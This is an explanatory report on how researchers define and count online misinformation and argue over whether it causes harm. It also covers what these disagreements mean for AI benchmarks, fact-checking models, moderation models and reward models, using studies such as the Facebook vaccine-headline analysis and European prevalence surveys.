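# How AI systems can penalise falsehood when people disagree about what counts as misinformation

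## What misinformation means and where an AI system must judge it

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intent of the person who spreads it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive. Developers test how often AI systems state falsehoods, fact-checkers use these systems to assess claims, and platforms use them to decide which posts to label, demote or remove. All three uses require someone to decide first what counts as false.

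Not everyone accepts the two definitions above. *Misinformation* (Zeng and Brennen, 2023) describes two usages. One keeps the terms separate, so that misinformation is an honest mistake and disinformation is a deliberate deception. The other treats disinformation as a subset of misinformation, as this report does. The second usage is easier to apply, because researchers can rarely establish what a person believed when sharing a post. Partly for that reason, a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, left intent out of its definition in *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025). It also left out harm, because researchers still disagree about how much harm misinformation does.

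### How far the definition stretches

The narrowest definition of misinformation covers only invented stories that imitate journalism, such as "Pope endorses Donald Trump". By that definition, misinformation makes up a tiny share of what Americans read and watch. A wider definition includes any false claim.

To count misinformation, researchers usually rely on shortcuts such as fact-checkers' verdicts on single claims or source-level ratings, which score the reliability of a whole website or outlet. In *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) accept both methods as partial. They define misinformation more broadly, as information that is "demonstrably false or otherwise misleading", and look for signs of manipulation in a headline whether or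 not a fact-checker has examined it. Their approach also covers misleading but accurate content, where each statement is true but the whole invites a false conclusion.

The National Academies committee defines misinformation about science as information that "asserts or implies" something "inconsistent with the weight of accepted scientific evidence at the time". The word "implies" extends the definition to some accurate statements. But the committee also wants evidence that people are actually misled, because a statement that informs one reader may mislead another, and a researcher's hunch can't show which has happened.

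Some researchers use the term even more loosely. *Defining Health Misinformation* (Pope, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) analysed 60 papers on health misinformation from 2016 to 2022. One counted anything that appeared to contradict childhood vaccination advice from two American health bodies. Others applied the label to parents' opinion that a vaccine was unnecessary, or to a mother's account of her son's illness after a shot. *Online COVID-19 Misinformation and Infodemic Governance During the Peak Pandemic Period*, a review of social media research from 2020 to 2022, excludes fears, opinions and experiences from misinformation unless they contain a checkable claim that is false or misleading. That seems the only workable rule for an AI system, since a fear is neither true nor false.

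Members of the public draw the line differently. Osman (2024), in *Public Evaluations of Misinformation and Motives for Sharing It*, asked 1,897 people in six countries which criteria they use to identify misinformation. The most common answer was opinion presented as fact, chosen by 71%, compared with 66% for claims that experts challenge. None of the academic definitions above puts opinion presented as fact at its centre. Osman recruited volunteers online, so the percentages do not describe whole populations.

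### One headline under each definition

In January 2021 the *Chicago Tribune* ran a story whose headline began "A 'healthy' doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID-19 vaccine" and added that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was investigating why. The doctor was Gregory Michael, a 56-year-old obstetrician in Miami Beach. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), the headline drew 54.9 million views on Facebook. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who saw the headline probably never opened it.

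| What counts as misinformation | Does the headline count? |
|---|---|
| Fabricated news | No. The death and the investigation were real. |
| Any false claim | No. Each statement was accurate. |
| Anything from an unreliable source | No. The *Tribune* is an established newspaper. |
| False or misleading content (van der Linden and colleagues) | Yes. They use this headline as their example. |
| Claims that conflict with the weight of scientific evidence (National Academies) | It depends on what the headline implies and what readers took from it. |
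| Only content that someone spreads to deceive (disinformation) | Not on the newspaper's part, as far as anyone has shown. Some people who reposted it may have meant to deceive. |

Van der Linden and colleagues argue that the headline "falsely implied causation where there was only correlation". But in *A Field's Dilemmas*, a 2024 Science feature on misinformation research, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan calls the label "misinformation" unhelpful for this story and objects to colleagues who "sweep up everything into this term".

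The judgement depends on which implication is meant. One possible implication is that the vaccine killed Michael. In April 2021 the county medical examiner's office attributed his death to immune thrombocytopenia, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the platelets that help blood to clot. It classed the death as natural and found "no medical certainty" that the shot had caused the disorder, as Associated Press' *Coroner* (2021) reported. But the examiners also thought it likely that vaccination could trigger the condition, and they found no infection or cancer that would explain it, according to the Miami Herald's *Miami Beach doctor died of natural causes after getting vaccine*. So the implication was unproven, but the evidence did not show it to be false.

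Suppose instead that the headline implied that the vaccine was too dangerous for healthy people in general. That does conflict with the weight of evidence, but the National Academies committee would still want to know whether readers drew that conclusion. The nearest evidence comes from the experiments that MIT Sloan describes. Headlines suggesting that the vaccine damages health lowered people's intention to get it, though a lower intention is not quite the same as a false belief.

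### What 150 researchers agreed on

Nyhan's objection is common among specialists. In *A survey of expert views on misinformation*, Altay, Berriche and colleagues (2023) put the question to 150 academics between December 2022 and January 2023. They found the respondents through publications, a conference committee, a French research network and recommendations from other respondents, and counted anyone who had done academic work on the subject as an expert.

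Only 43% of respondents chose the most popular definition, "false and misleading information". Another 30% chose the same words with "spread unintentionally" added. In total, 57% of the qualitative researchers and 30% of the quantitative ones chose a definition that required the spreader to act unintentionally.

Large majorities of respondents agreed that pseudoscience (85%), conspiracy theories (79%), lies (75%) and deepfakes (73%) are misinformation, and 77% disagreed that satire is. Disciplines differed on other categories. Among psychologists, 72% counted propaganda as misinformation and 64% counted hyperpartisan news, compared with 36% and 23% of political scientists. For clickbait headlines, the category nearest to the *Tribune* story, the figures were 54% of psychologists, 65% of computational scientists and 22% of political scientists. Only 22 political scientists took part, so the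 last figure represents about five people. Some of the gap may also come from different understandings of the terms, because Altay and colleagues let respondents interpret each category for themselves.

The respondents leaned heavily to the left. In the survey's demographics appendix, Altay and colleagues list 126 people left of centre, 15 in the centre, 7 slightly to the right and none further right. This does not make their answers wrong, and with so little political variety, their split over propaganda is unlikely to have been partisan. But seven people are too few to show where right-leaning scholars would draw the boundary around hyperpartisan news. Most respondents were also from Western democracies.

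### Where AI systems come in

These disagreements affect three uses of AI. A truthfulness benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, which developers use to measure how often a model states falsehoods. A fact-checking model takes a claim and returns a verdict, usually with evidence. A moderation model sorts posts on a platform and flags or acts on those that break the platform's rules.

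Each use requires a ground truth, the set of verdicts that developers use to train or score the model. These verdicts are less certain than the name suggests. Zeng and Brennen note that researchers usually base them on the best available evidence and expert consensus, which is much easier for some topics than for others. Political claims are usually open to challenge. If the people who compile the verdicts label the *Tribune* headline misinformation, a model that calls it accurate is marked wrong.

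Ground truth can also shape a model's behaviour through a reward model, a second model that learns to score answers, typically from examples that people have rated. The developer then trains the main model to produce answers that score well. If the raters marked down a certain claim, the reward model learns to mark it down, and the main model learns to stop making it. A debatable rating can therefore affect a great many conversations without users ever seeing it.

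In all three uses, people or the models they build must decide which claims to check, what each claim asserts, whether it is true, and what to do if it is not.

### Choosing claims and reading them

Nobody can check everything, so the choice of what to check matters even when every verdict is right. A benchmark containing only falsehoods popular on one side of politics would not measure a model's errors about the other side's falsehoods. Jennifer Allen, who led the Facebook research, told MIT Sloan that moderators concentrate on the most blatantly false content, which may not be the most harmful. She wants platforms to prioritise accounts with the largest followings as well. Prioritising reach would quickly turn up the *Tribune* headline, which a system looking only for blatant falsehood would miss.

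Someone then has to say what the claim is. In late 2021 Lead Stories, a fact-checking company that works for Facebook, took issue with an investigation in the medical journal *BMJ* into a contractor on Pfizer's vaccine trial. Anti-vaccine activists had republished the article word for word. When criticised, Lead Stories complained that the article "can be easily misinterpreted to mean something it doesn't". According to *Viral Suppression* (Stilgoe, 2023), the company was concerned about the article's heavy traffic and its use in narratives that went beyond its stated claims. The journal's side also complained, in criticism carried by the New Statesman, that fact-checkers are not transparent or consistent enough in how they choose pieces to review.

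Someone who checks only literal statements will miss the *Tribune* headline and similar cases. Checking what an audience might conclude can catch them, but it makes authors answerable for the worst use anyone finds for their work, and the checker has to guess what that use is. An AI system faces the same choice whenever it turns a post into a claim to check, and the post's author may not recognise that claim as their own.

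### Reaching a verdict

A claim can be "disputed" in quite different senses, and a fair verdict depends on which one applies.

In this report, a contested claim is one on which informed people disagree after seeing the same evidence. One example is the claim that the vaccine set off Michael's illness. While the investigation was still running, Snopes' *Did COVID-19 Vaccination Cause Dr. Gregory Michael’s Death?* (2021) acknowledged "legitimate scientific debate", and the fact-checking outlet Logically Facts called it misleading "at the time of writing" to imply that the vaccine had killed him. Afterwards, Pfizer still saw no direct connection, and the examiners left the question unresolved. A model can fairly penalise a confident answer either way, but it has no good ground for penalising someone who finds the link plausible.

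In other disputes, the two sides mostly agree on the data but weigh the outcomes differently. The National Academies committee gives the example of breast cancer screening. Starting mammograms at 40 finds more cancers but causes more false alarms. Starting at 50 avoids unnecessary diagnoses and saves resources but misses some cases. Data support either choice, yet advocates have accused each other in peer-reviewed journals of spreading misinformation or giving unethical advice. Official American guidance now favours starting at 40. If an answer key were copied from that guidance, a model would be marked factually wrong for giving any other age, even though the choice depends on a judgement about acceptable risk.

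The claim that vaccines cause autism is different from both. Many people assert it, but researchers have studied the question at length and the weight of evidence is decisively against it. Public disagreement is no reason for a model to present the question as open.

Sorting claims into these groups requires judgement, and people have motives to get it wrong. They can protect a false claim from correction by calling a settled question contested, or silence the other side by treating an open debate as settled. The right classification also changes over time. Early in the pandemic, the consensus was that COVID-19 spread through surfaces, and it later shifted to airborne transmission. Hydroxychloroquine went from a possible treatment to an ineffective one within months. A system using a ground truth compiled in early 2020 would have penalised some people for claims that later proved correct,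 so each verdict needs a date and someone to revise it.

### Setting the penalty

People can agree that something is misinformation and still disagree on what to do about it. Of the researchers Altay and colleagues surveyed, 80% supported content moderation in general and 63% supported removing misinformation, but only 53% wanted platforms to penalise people for sharing it. While 33% were in favour of shadow banning, where a platform restricts users without other users knowing, 46% were against it.

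If a benchmark's scoring penalises "I don't know" as much as a falsehood, a model scores better by guessing. If training penalises falsehoods heavily and hedging not at all, a model can learn to hedge about everything, including whether vaccines cause autism.

A platform's penalty can also fail to match its verdict. Facebook labelled the *BMJ* article "Missing context" and warned that the information could mislead people. According to Medical Brief, it also told users who tried to share the article that people who repeatedly shared "false information" might have their posts moved lower in the news feed. The threatened penalty was for falsehood, although Facebook had labelled the article only as missing context. This mismatch is hard to avoid when a moderation model returns only "misinformation" or "not misinformation", because its output does not record whether the content was false or lacked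 context.

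## How common misinformation is, and why the counts differ

Careful estimates of how much misinformation people see range from about 0.1% to 25%. They differ mostly because researchers count different things and divide by different totals. The true rate matters for moderation because when falsehoods are rarer, a larger share of the posts a model flags are true.

An invented example shows how much those choices can change the answer. Someone sees 1,000 items online in a week. Most are friends' photos, sports clips and adverts, and 100 are news. One news item is a fabrication, and nine are accurate but misleading, like the *Chicago Tribune* headline about the Miami doctor.

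| What counts as misinformation | Share of all 1,000 items | Share of the 100 news items |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated stories only (1 item) | 0.1% | 1% |
| Fabricated and misleading stories (10 items) | 1% | 10% |

The answers differ by a factor of 100, although nobody disputes the facts about the items. The table also contains 1% twice with different meanings, so two studies can report the same percentage even when their findings conflict.

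### The evidence that it is rare

In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, a review in *Nature*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue that most people see very little false content. They object to large numbers reported without a denominator. Before the 2016 US election, for example, posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook, a figure the press repeated widely, but those posts made up only 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. In the first quarter of 2023, the 20 most viewed Facebook posts in the US drew 776 million views, only 0.04% of the total. The *Tribune* headline's 54.9 million views would be about 0.003% of that total. Almost any single item would be a tiny share of a total that large, whether or not it did any harm.

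The review gathers shares from several studies, along with the public's own guess:

| Share | Of what | What researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Americans' media diet, including television | Fake news websites |
| 0.1–4.4% | Web traffic in the US, UK, France and Germany, 2017–2021 | Untrustworthy websites |
| 5.9% | Americans' visits to news sites around the 2016 election | 490 untrustworthy websites |
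| 6.7% | Political links on Twitter during the 2016 campaign | Untrustworthy sources |
| 65% | News that Americans see on social media | What Americans themselves guess is misinformation |

Altay, Berriche and Acerbi (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *Misinformation on Misinformation*. They stress that people spend little time on news, which makes up 14% of the American media diet and 3% of the time French people spend online. Misinformation makes up 0.15% of the American media diet and 0.16% of French people's time online, so the two countries look almost identical. But measured against news alone, misinformation comes to roughly 1% in the US and 5% in France.

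They also warn that growth rates can mislead. According to one estimate, traffic to untrustworthy websites rose by 70% between 2019 and 2020, against 47% for trustworthy ones, which led to a headline about the rise of misinformation. In absolute terms, untrustworthy sites gained 30 million views between March 2019 and March 2020, while trustworthy sites gained 2 billion.

People consume this material unevenly, so the typical person sees even less of it than the averages suggest. During and just after the 2016 campaign, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites. In the French study that Altay, Berriche and Acerbi cite, 61% of participants visited no unreliable source in 30 days. But a tiny share of total reading can still involve many people. In *Selective Exposure to Misinformation*, Guess, Nyhan and Reifler (2018) estimated that about one in four Americans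 visited a fake news site around the 2016 election, which is possible if most of them rarely went back.

Measuring engagement, meaning likes, shares and comments, can also inflate the numbers. Researchers can collect engagement data more easily than data on what people see, but people share different things from what they read. Budak and colleagues cite a study in which fake news sites received 7.0% of clicks on links that Facebook users had publicly shared at least 100 times, compared with 2.5% of clicks in representative data. Even specialists can confuse what people share with what they see. Budak and colleagues describe the 6.7% figure as the percentage of political links people saw on Twitter, whereas Yang, Davis and Hindman, in *Visual Misinformation on Facebook*, describe it as a percentage of the links people posted.

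### What source-level ratings get wrong

Most of these low figures are based on source-level ratings. Researchers cannot check millions of articles one by one, so they count visits or links to websites on a list of unreliable sources.

This method can count accurate articles as misinformation and miss misleading ones. Suppose that in the example above, the website that published the fabricated story also published four of the accurate articles, while the nine misleading stories came from established newspapers. A researcher with a list of bad websites would count five items, only one of them false, and would miss all nine misleading stories. The result, 5% of news, is too high for anyone who cares only about fabrication and too low for anyone who also counts misleading content.

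Budak and colleagues acknowledge errors in both directions, and note that most studies lack data on what people see inside platforms, especially in phone apps. They still regard the conclusion as clear, because studies with different lists and denominators keep producing low numbers. That agreement is decent evidence about unreliable websites but weaker evidence about misinformation in general, since studies that all miss the same material will agree with one another however much misinformation it contains.

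Counts based on fact-checkers' flags may leave out a lot of misleading content. In the Facebook research that MIT Sloan describes, users saw far more vaccine-sceptical content that no fact-checker had flagged than flagged falsehoods. A count of flagged items would have missed most of the content that interested the researchers. But some of the unflagged content was not misleading, so its volume does not measure misinformation either.

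The 0.1% figure also leaves out misinformation on television. Its denominator includes television, but its numerator includes only fake news websites, so every false claim on a cable channel makes misinformation look slightly rarer. Altay and colleagues concede that hardly anyone has studied misinformation on television, and cite a finding that Donald Trump's tweets spent 32 hours on cable news during his last year in office. Not all of those tweets were false, but the numerator would exclude even the false ones. Budak and colleagues themselves call mainstream media a key route by which false claims reach broad audiences.

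### The evidence that it is common enough to matter

Ecker, Tay and colleagues reply in *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* (2024) that the prevalence of misinformation is "nonnegligible if reasonably inclusive definitions are applied". They also argue that misinformation changes beliefs and behaviour. In *Misinformation is a symptom* (2026), however, Altay and Mercier see it mainly as a sign of deeper problems such as mistrust.

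The argument about prevalence depends heavily on the word "reasonably". Altay, Berriche and Acerbi agree that broader definitions produce bigger counts. They cite a 2016 BuzzFeed analysis in which fake news drew more engagement on Facebook than real news. The fake category included hyperpartisan sources such as Fox News, and without them reliable news drew much more engagement than fake news. Counting everything a partisan broadcaster publishes as misinformation seems hard to defend, because much of it is neither false nor misleading. Counting individual items like the *Tribune* headline is easier to defend, but then someone has to judge each item.

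Yang and colleagues did this for political images on Facebook. A meme or doctored photograph usually carries no link, so a researcher who counts links to bad websites will miss it. Yang, Hindman and Davis (2023) wrote in an article for general readers, *Visual misinformation is widespread on Facebook, and often undercounted by researchers*, that the earlier low counts "missed most of the story".

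The team collected more than 13 million image posts from US political pages and public groups between August and October 2020. They took 1,000 posts about US politics from a random sample of these, and two of the authors labelled each one. They counted as misinformation conspiracy theories without evidence, elements of known disinformation campaigns, and facts in a context that would lead an average news consumer to a false conclusion. They left out satire and ordinary partisan exaggeration. Their definition also includes "claims that are falsifiable", which literally covers any checkable statement, though they presumably meant claims that turned out to be false.

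By these criteria, 226 of the 1,000 posts (23%) contained misinformation. The 2023 journal version of the study reports the same rate, and 20% in a separate sample of images showing political figures. In the random sample, the coders found misinformation in about 39% of right-leaning posts and 5% of left-leaning ones. The two coders agreed on more than 90% of a test set, but they could still have shared a bias.

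The 23% does not contradict the 0.1%, because the two figures have very different denominators. Yang and colleagues divided by political images only. They drew 4,000 image posts to get their 1,000 political ones, so if those were all the political posts in the draw, misleading political images made up about 6% of it. They also counted posts rather than views, so an image seen by ten people counted as much as one seen by a million. Smaller groups posted more misinformation, which suggests that the share of views might be lower. But widely shared images were often misleading too, including about 30% of the 300 US political images shared most in groups and 26% of the 300 shared most on pages.

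### Newer counts from Europe

A European project has since combined the strengths of both approaches, weighting posts by views and having fact-checkers judge each one. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) covers six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain in October 2025. The team gathered 3.3 million posts on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. They then drew 500 posts for each platform and country, weighted so that a video with a million views was 100 times as likely to enter the sample as one with 10,000.

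The fact-checkers labelled a post as misinformation if it stated or clearly implied a false or misleading claim that might cause public harm. They labelled a post "borderline" if it contributed to a misleading narrative without necessarily containing an outright falsehood, and "abusive" if it contained hate speech, spam or similar material.

| Platform | Misinformation | Misinformation, borderline and abusive posts together |
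|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25% | 43% |
| Facebook | 15% | 34% |
| YouTube | 12% | 27% |
| X | 11% | 32% |
| Instagram | 8% | 16% |
| LinkedIn | 1% | 4% |

The first row gives misinformation as a share of credible, unverifiable and misinforming TikTok posts on five topics, which the team chose partly because they attract falsehoods. It excludes entertainment, sport and satire, so it does not mean that a quarter of all TikTok posts are false.

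The search terms also raise the numbers. Half of the roughly 100 keywords in each language were neutral, such as "Zelensky". The rest were ambiguous terms such as "vaccine side effects" or phrases typical of false claims, such as "climate scam". Fact-checkers dropped a keyword from this second half if the first 20 search results contained no viral misinformation. This is a reasonable way to find misinformation, but the resulting sample contains more of it than an ordinary user would see, even on these topics. LinkedIn was the only platform to supply the random sample the team had asked for, so its 1% may not be strictly comparable with the other figures.

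Members of the project tested how much such choices matter in *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed the first round of data, from March and April 2025. Using the same posts, they put TikTok's share at 20.1% with the denominator described above and 11.2% when they divided by every post the fact-checkers had labelled.

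They then estimated the uncertainty from the choice of keywords by repeatedly drawing random sets of keywords from the list and recalculating the share. Sampling error alone gave TikTok a range of 17.9% to 22.6%, and allowing for keyword choice widened it to 12.6% to 25.5%. Disagreement between fact-checkers shifted the estimates slightly but widened the ranges much less than keyword choice did. TikTok's apparent rise from 20% in spring to 25% in October could therefore be partly or wholly noise. The order of the platforms is more reliable, at least at the extremes, with TikTok highest and LinkedIn lowest in both rounds.

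The reanalysis also does not capture any differences in strictness between countries' fact-checkers. In spring 2025, TikTok's share was 43% in France but only 8% in Spain, again with only credible, unverifiable and misinforming posts in the denominator. French users may see five times as much misinformation. But in each country one junior fact-checker labelled the whole sample, and a senior colleague reviewed a fifth of it. The statistical model allows for disagreement between the two, but it can't show whether the French pair were stricter than the Spanish pair, because the pairs never labelled the same posts.

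The content also differs from the political fake news that dominated research after 2016. In October 2025, health made up 43% of the misinformation in the sample and about 80% of the misinformation on Instagram. The most common narrative was that diet or folk remedies can treat major diseases, with examples such as the claim that lemon detoxifies the body. A list of fake news websites would catch little of this content. A single percentage also counts a lemon video the same as a fabricated war crime, and one could reasonably question whether they belong in the same count.

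These data may also explain part of the public's 65% guess. On YouTube, the fact-checkers rated 21% of relevant posts credible and 27% problematic. They could not verify the remaining 52% or so, often because the posts were opinion. In Osman's survey, the most common criterion for misinformation was opinion presented as fact. A viewer who applied that criterion to YouTube could arrive at 65% without making a factual error. This explanation is only a possibility, because the guess came from Americans and the posts from Europe, but it is a reason not to attribute the whole gap to public ignorance.

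### How much of it AI generates

Fact-checkers on the European project also looked for AI-generated images and video in the posts they had labelled as misinformation. They found AI-generated content in 24% of these posts on TikTok, 19% on YouTube, 7% on Facebook, 4% on X and 3% on Instagram, and in none on LinkedIn. Only 16.5% of the AI-generated misinformation had a visible label saying it was AI-generated.

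These percentages are shares of misinformation, not of everything people see. Multiplying them by the overall misinformation rates suggests that AI-generated misinformation made up about 6% of TikTok posts in the main measure and a little over 2% on YouTube. The figures also don't measure how much AI-generated content is accurate.

Health was again the most common topic, making up 57% of the AI-generated misinformation on TikTok and 61% on YouTube. One YouTube channel featured "Dr. Isabela Navarro", an AI-generated doctor with a white coat and fake diplomas, who claimed in a video that honey raises testosterone in humans. The video had 61,700 views and no AI label.

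Science Feedback describes these numbers as a sign of rapid growth. That is plausible, but the team did not measure AI-generated content in its first round, so it had no earlier figure of its own for comparison. The true share may also be higher, because the fact-checkers looked for AI-generated images and video by eye and did not try to identify AI-written text. As generators improve, people will miss more of their output, so a count made this way could fall even as the real amount rises.

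### Thin evidence elsewhere

Nearly all the figures above come from the US and Europe. Budak and colleagues expect higher levels elsewhere, especially where reliable news outlets are scarce or governments restrict the press. They also point to weaker moderation there. In 2020, only 13% of the hours Facebook spent finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content went to countries other than the US. As of 2021, Facebook was available in 110 languages but had people reviewing content in only 70.

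That is a reason to expect more misinformation, but it is not a measurement of it. Some of the few direct studies are of WhatsApp. Yang and colleagues cite one team that collected about 550,000 images from public political groups in Brazil and India, and another that analysed 1.6 million images from public groups in India. Both teams found a good deal of misinformation. But researchers can join only the public groups, which may be quite different from private family chats.

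The claim that misinformation is rare is based on data from a handful of rich countries, mostly from before 2022 and mostly about websites. Budak and colleagues acknowledge the geographical limit, which deserves more prominence than it usually gets when people quote the 0.1% figure.

### What would settle the matter

The main obstacle is that nobody has data on everything a person sees, as Sander van der Linden says in the Undark podcast episode *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (2024). People move between Instagram, WhatsApp and TikTok, watch cable news and talk to neighbours, and no dataset combines all of these.

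A better study would recruit a representative panel in each country and record, with members' consent, what appears on their phones and televisions. Private messages would be the hardest to record. Platforms could also supply random samples weighted by views, which would remove the need for keyword searches. The European team asked all six platforms for random samples under the EU's Digital Services Act. LinkedIn provided one, TikTok and YouTube offered only search access, and X refused. Budak and colleagues suggest secure facilities where approved researchers can analyse sensitive data without taking it away, as they already can with confidential US census records.

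If 1% of users see most of the false content, an average won't show how much those users see or whether they went looking for it. Researchers should therefore report results for the heaviest consumers as well as the typical person, and include countries where moderation is weak.

The labelling needs to change too. Fact-checkers from different countries, and preferably with different politics, should judge some of the same items, so that researchers can separate differences in content from differences in strictness. They should record fabricated, false and misleading content separately. For misleading items, they should also test what readers conclude, as the National Academies committee recommends.

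Even then, researchers could not use data to settle whether the *Tribune* headline should count as misinformation. But if they publish the label for every item, anyone who rejects their definition can recount the items using a different one. Amarasinghe and colleagues have already released their labelled posts.

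## Whether misinformation causes harm or only reflects deeper problems

How often people see misinformation does not show how it affects them. In spring 2020, methanol poisoning sickened almost 6,000 people in Iran and killed about 800. News stories blamed rumours that drinking alcohol protects against COVID-19, and the World Health Organization highlighted the deaths as a clear case of harm from misinformation. But Science reported that such outbreaks are common in Iran, where ordinary alcohol is illegal and bootleggers often use industrial methanol. Later research suggested that most victims had been drinking for pleasure or escape. The rumours probably contributed to some of the deaths, but nobody knows how many people would have died without them.

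### The exchange in American Psychologist

Psychologists have debated this question in the journal *American Psychologist*. The exchange began with a 2025 paper in which Ecker and colleagues reviewed the literature and concluded that misinformation changes important beliefs and behaviour, rejecting the claim that it has no causal influence on notable political or behavioural outcomes. They were particularly worried that policymakers would take the sceptics to mean that misinformation is safe to ignore.

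Altay and Mercier replied in 2026 that they don't think anyone should ignore misinformation. They accepted that it shapes the specific form that false beliefs take, such as the belief that vaccines cause autism, but denied that it therefore causes people to refuse vaccines. In their view, problems such as mistrust and polarisation explain both why people accept false claims and why they behave as they do.

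Hugo Mercier made this argument more fully on the Undark podcast. He thinks people's natural reaction to vaccination is to refuse, because it means taking material from a sick person, processing it and injecting it into a healthy baby. He therefore sees most parents' acceptance as the thing to explain. In his account, some of those who refuse then look for claims that justify their reluctance, and other people supply those claims.

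In *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause*, Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026) argued that social problems make people more likely to believe misinformation, which can then make those problems worse. They also argued that a fair estimate of misinformation's impact must include its indirect effects, and that the right policy depends on the behaviour, the context and the particular misinformation.

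### What would change if the false claims disappeared

Vaccine refusal illustrates the disagreement. If misinformation is a direct cause, parents refuse a vaccine because false claims persuade them that it is dangerous. If distrust is a common cause, it makes parents receptive to the false claims and separately makes them refuse. If influence runs both ways, distrust makes parents receptive to the false claims, which then prompt some refusals and deepen the distrust.

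| Model | Refusals soon after the claims vanish | Refusals some years later |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation as a direct cause | Fall | Stay lower |
| Distrust as a common cause | Stay the same, with parents giving other reasons | Stay the same, unless something else restores trust |
| Influence in both directions | Fall somewhat | Fall further if trust recovers |

A correlation between believing a false claim about a vaccine and refusing the vaccine doesn't show whether the claim caused the refusals or distrust led to both. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 parents distrust doctors. Half of the distrustful parents and 5% of the others would refuse the vaccine whatever they read. The claim convinces 80 of the distrustful parents and 20 of the others. It causes no refusals, but 41% of the parents who believe it refuse the vaccine, compared with 6% of those who don't.

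Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues used the same thought experiment against the sceptics in an earlier comment, *Thinking Clearly About Misinformation*. They argued that if misinformation were merely a symptom, nothing would change when it disappeared, which is clearly implausible. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks misinformation has no effects, but a weaker one to Altay and Mercier, who accept that beliefs would change and dispute only whether behaviour would.

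Tay and colleagues also compare misinformation to a lit match. A fire needs both a match and oxygen, but people blame the match because oxygen is nearly always present and whoever struck the match should have expected it. In the same way, they argue, a person's low trust in science does not excuse someone who spreads a false claim about a vaccine. The comparison is persuasive about blame, but it could work against them as an explanation, because they say the better explanation depends partly on which factor is rarer. In a country where false claims are easy to find and most people trust their doctors, distrust is the rarer factor, so it may be the better explanation.

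Their point about indirect effects is harder for the sceptics to answer. A Republican who recognises a Democrat's claim as false may think worse of Democrats, and vice versa, so a falsehood can polarise people without deceiving them. Friends or mainstream news outlets can also repeat the gist of a false story to people who never saw the original. Ecker, Spearing and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation as strategy*, add that some people spread falsehoods to create uncertainty, which undermines trust in institutions even if nobody believes any particular claim. An experiment that only measures whether people believe one false headline would miss all of these effects.

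### The Facebook study

In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how much vaccine content on Facebook had reduced Americans' willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine. They reasoned that content can have a large effect only if it both reaches people and persuades them, so they measured reach and persuasiveness separately and combined the results.

VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes two online experiments that measured persuasion. In one, 8,603 Americans answered questions about their willingness to get vaccinated before and after seeing either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of vaccine misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked. A single piece of misinformation lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average. The effect did not differ significantly by political party, age, gender or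 earlier intentions, but it varied substantially between items. Being false was not enough for a headline to lower intentions.

The other experiment repeated the procedure with 10,122 people and 90 widely shared vaccine articles. Separate raters scored the headlines for how surprising, plausible and familiar they were, which party they favoured, and whether they suggested the vaccine was harmful or helpful to health. Only the suggestion of harm consistently predicted a headline's effect. False headlines lowered intentions to get vaccinated more than true ones, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for the suggestion of harm. Whether a headline came from a mainstream or low-quality site also made no significant difference.

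The team then used people's ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine links. These were links that Facebook users had publicly shared more than 100 times in the first three months of 2021. Facebook's own data showed how many people had viewed each one. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* gives the main results:

| | Links that fact-checkers flagged | Unflagged vaccine-sceptical links |
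|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.7 million | Hundreds of millions |
| Typical effect on someone who saw one | Larger | Smaller |
| Estimated fall in vaccination intentions, averaged over all US users | 0.05 points | 2.28 points |

The estimated effect of the unflagged content was therefore about 46 times as large. A rough calculation shows that the flagged content did so little because it got relatively few views. Facebook had about 233 million US users, so 8.7 million views is about one for every 27 users. If each view lowers intentions by 1.5 points, the average drop across all users is about 0.06 points, close to the published figure. The *Chicago Tribune* headline about the Miami doctor alone drew more than six times as many views as all the flagged links together.

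The researchers also estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans could have got vaccinated without the vaccine-sceptical content. A fall of 2.3 points among 233 million people would be more than 5 million changed intentions, but the estimate is lower because it allows for people who don't do what they intend. MIT Sloan rightly calls this part of the analysis exploratory. It extends results from 130 headlines to thousands of others, and it relies on what people said just after a survey showed them a headline, whereas Facebook users often scroll past.

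Weighting each headline's effect by its views also assumes that a tenth alarming headline has as much effect as the first. Later headlines seem quite likely to have less, since van der Linden and colleagues report that repetition raises belief in a claim most during the first few exposures. If so, the estimate is too high. But the data covered only links, not videos, photos or plain text posts, so the full effect of Facebook content could be larger.

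Facebook deliberately showed flagged links to fewer people, and the study can't show how many would have seen them otherwise. So the small figure for those links isn't evidence that fact-checking was pointless, either.

### Why both sides can use the result

Van der Linden and colleagues count the *Tribune* headline as misinformation, so they cite the study as evidence of harm. Someone who thinks the alarm is exaggerated can cite the same study to show that outright falsehoods had a tiny effect. Allen and Rand themselves say in *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away ‘Fake News’* (Scientific American) that the debate "largely hinges on definitions". They think that fabricated news has little demonstrated effect on politics, and that misleading coverage from reputable outlets and false statements by politicians do much more to misinform the public.

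The content with the largest estimated effect was mostly not false, so anyone who cites the study as evidence that misinformation causes harm needs a definition of misinformation that includes accurate reporting. But sceptics have to explain why randomly chosen people changed their intentions after seeing a single headline. If misinformation only gave reluctant people an excuse, it should have had little effect on people who already planned to get vaccinated, yet the first experiment found no significant difference between its effect on them and on others.

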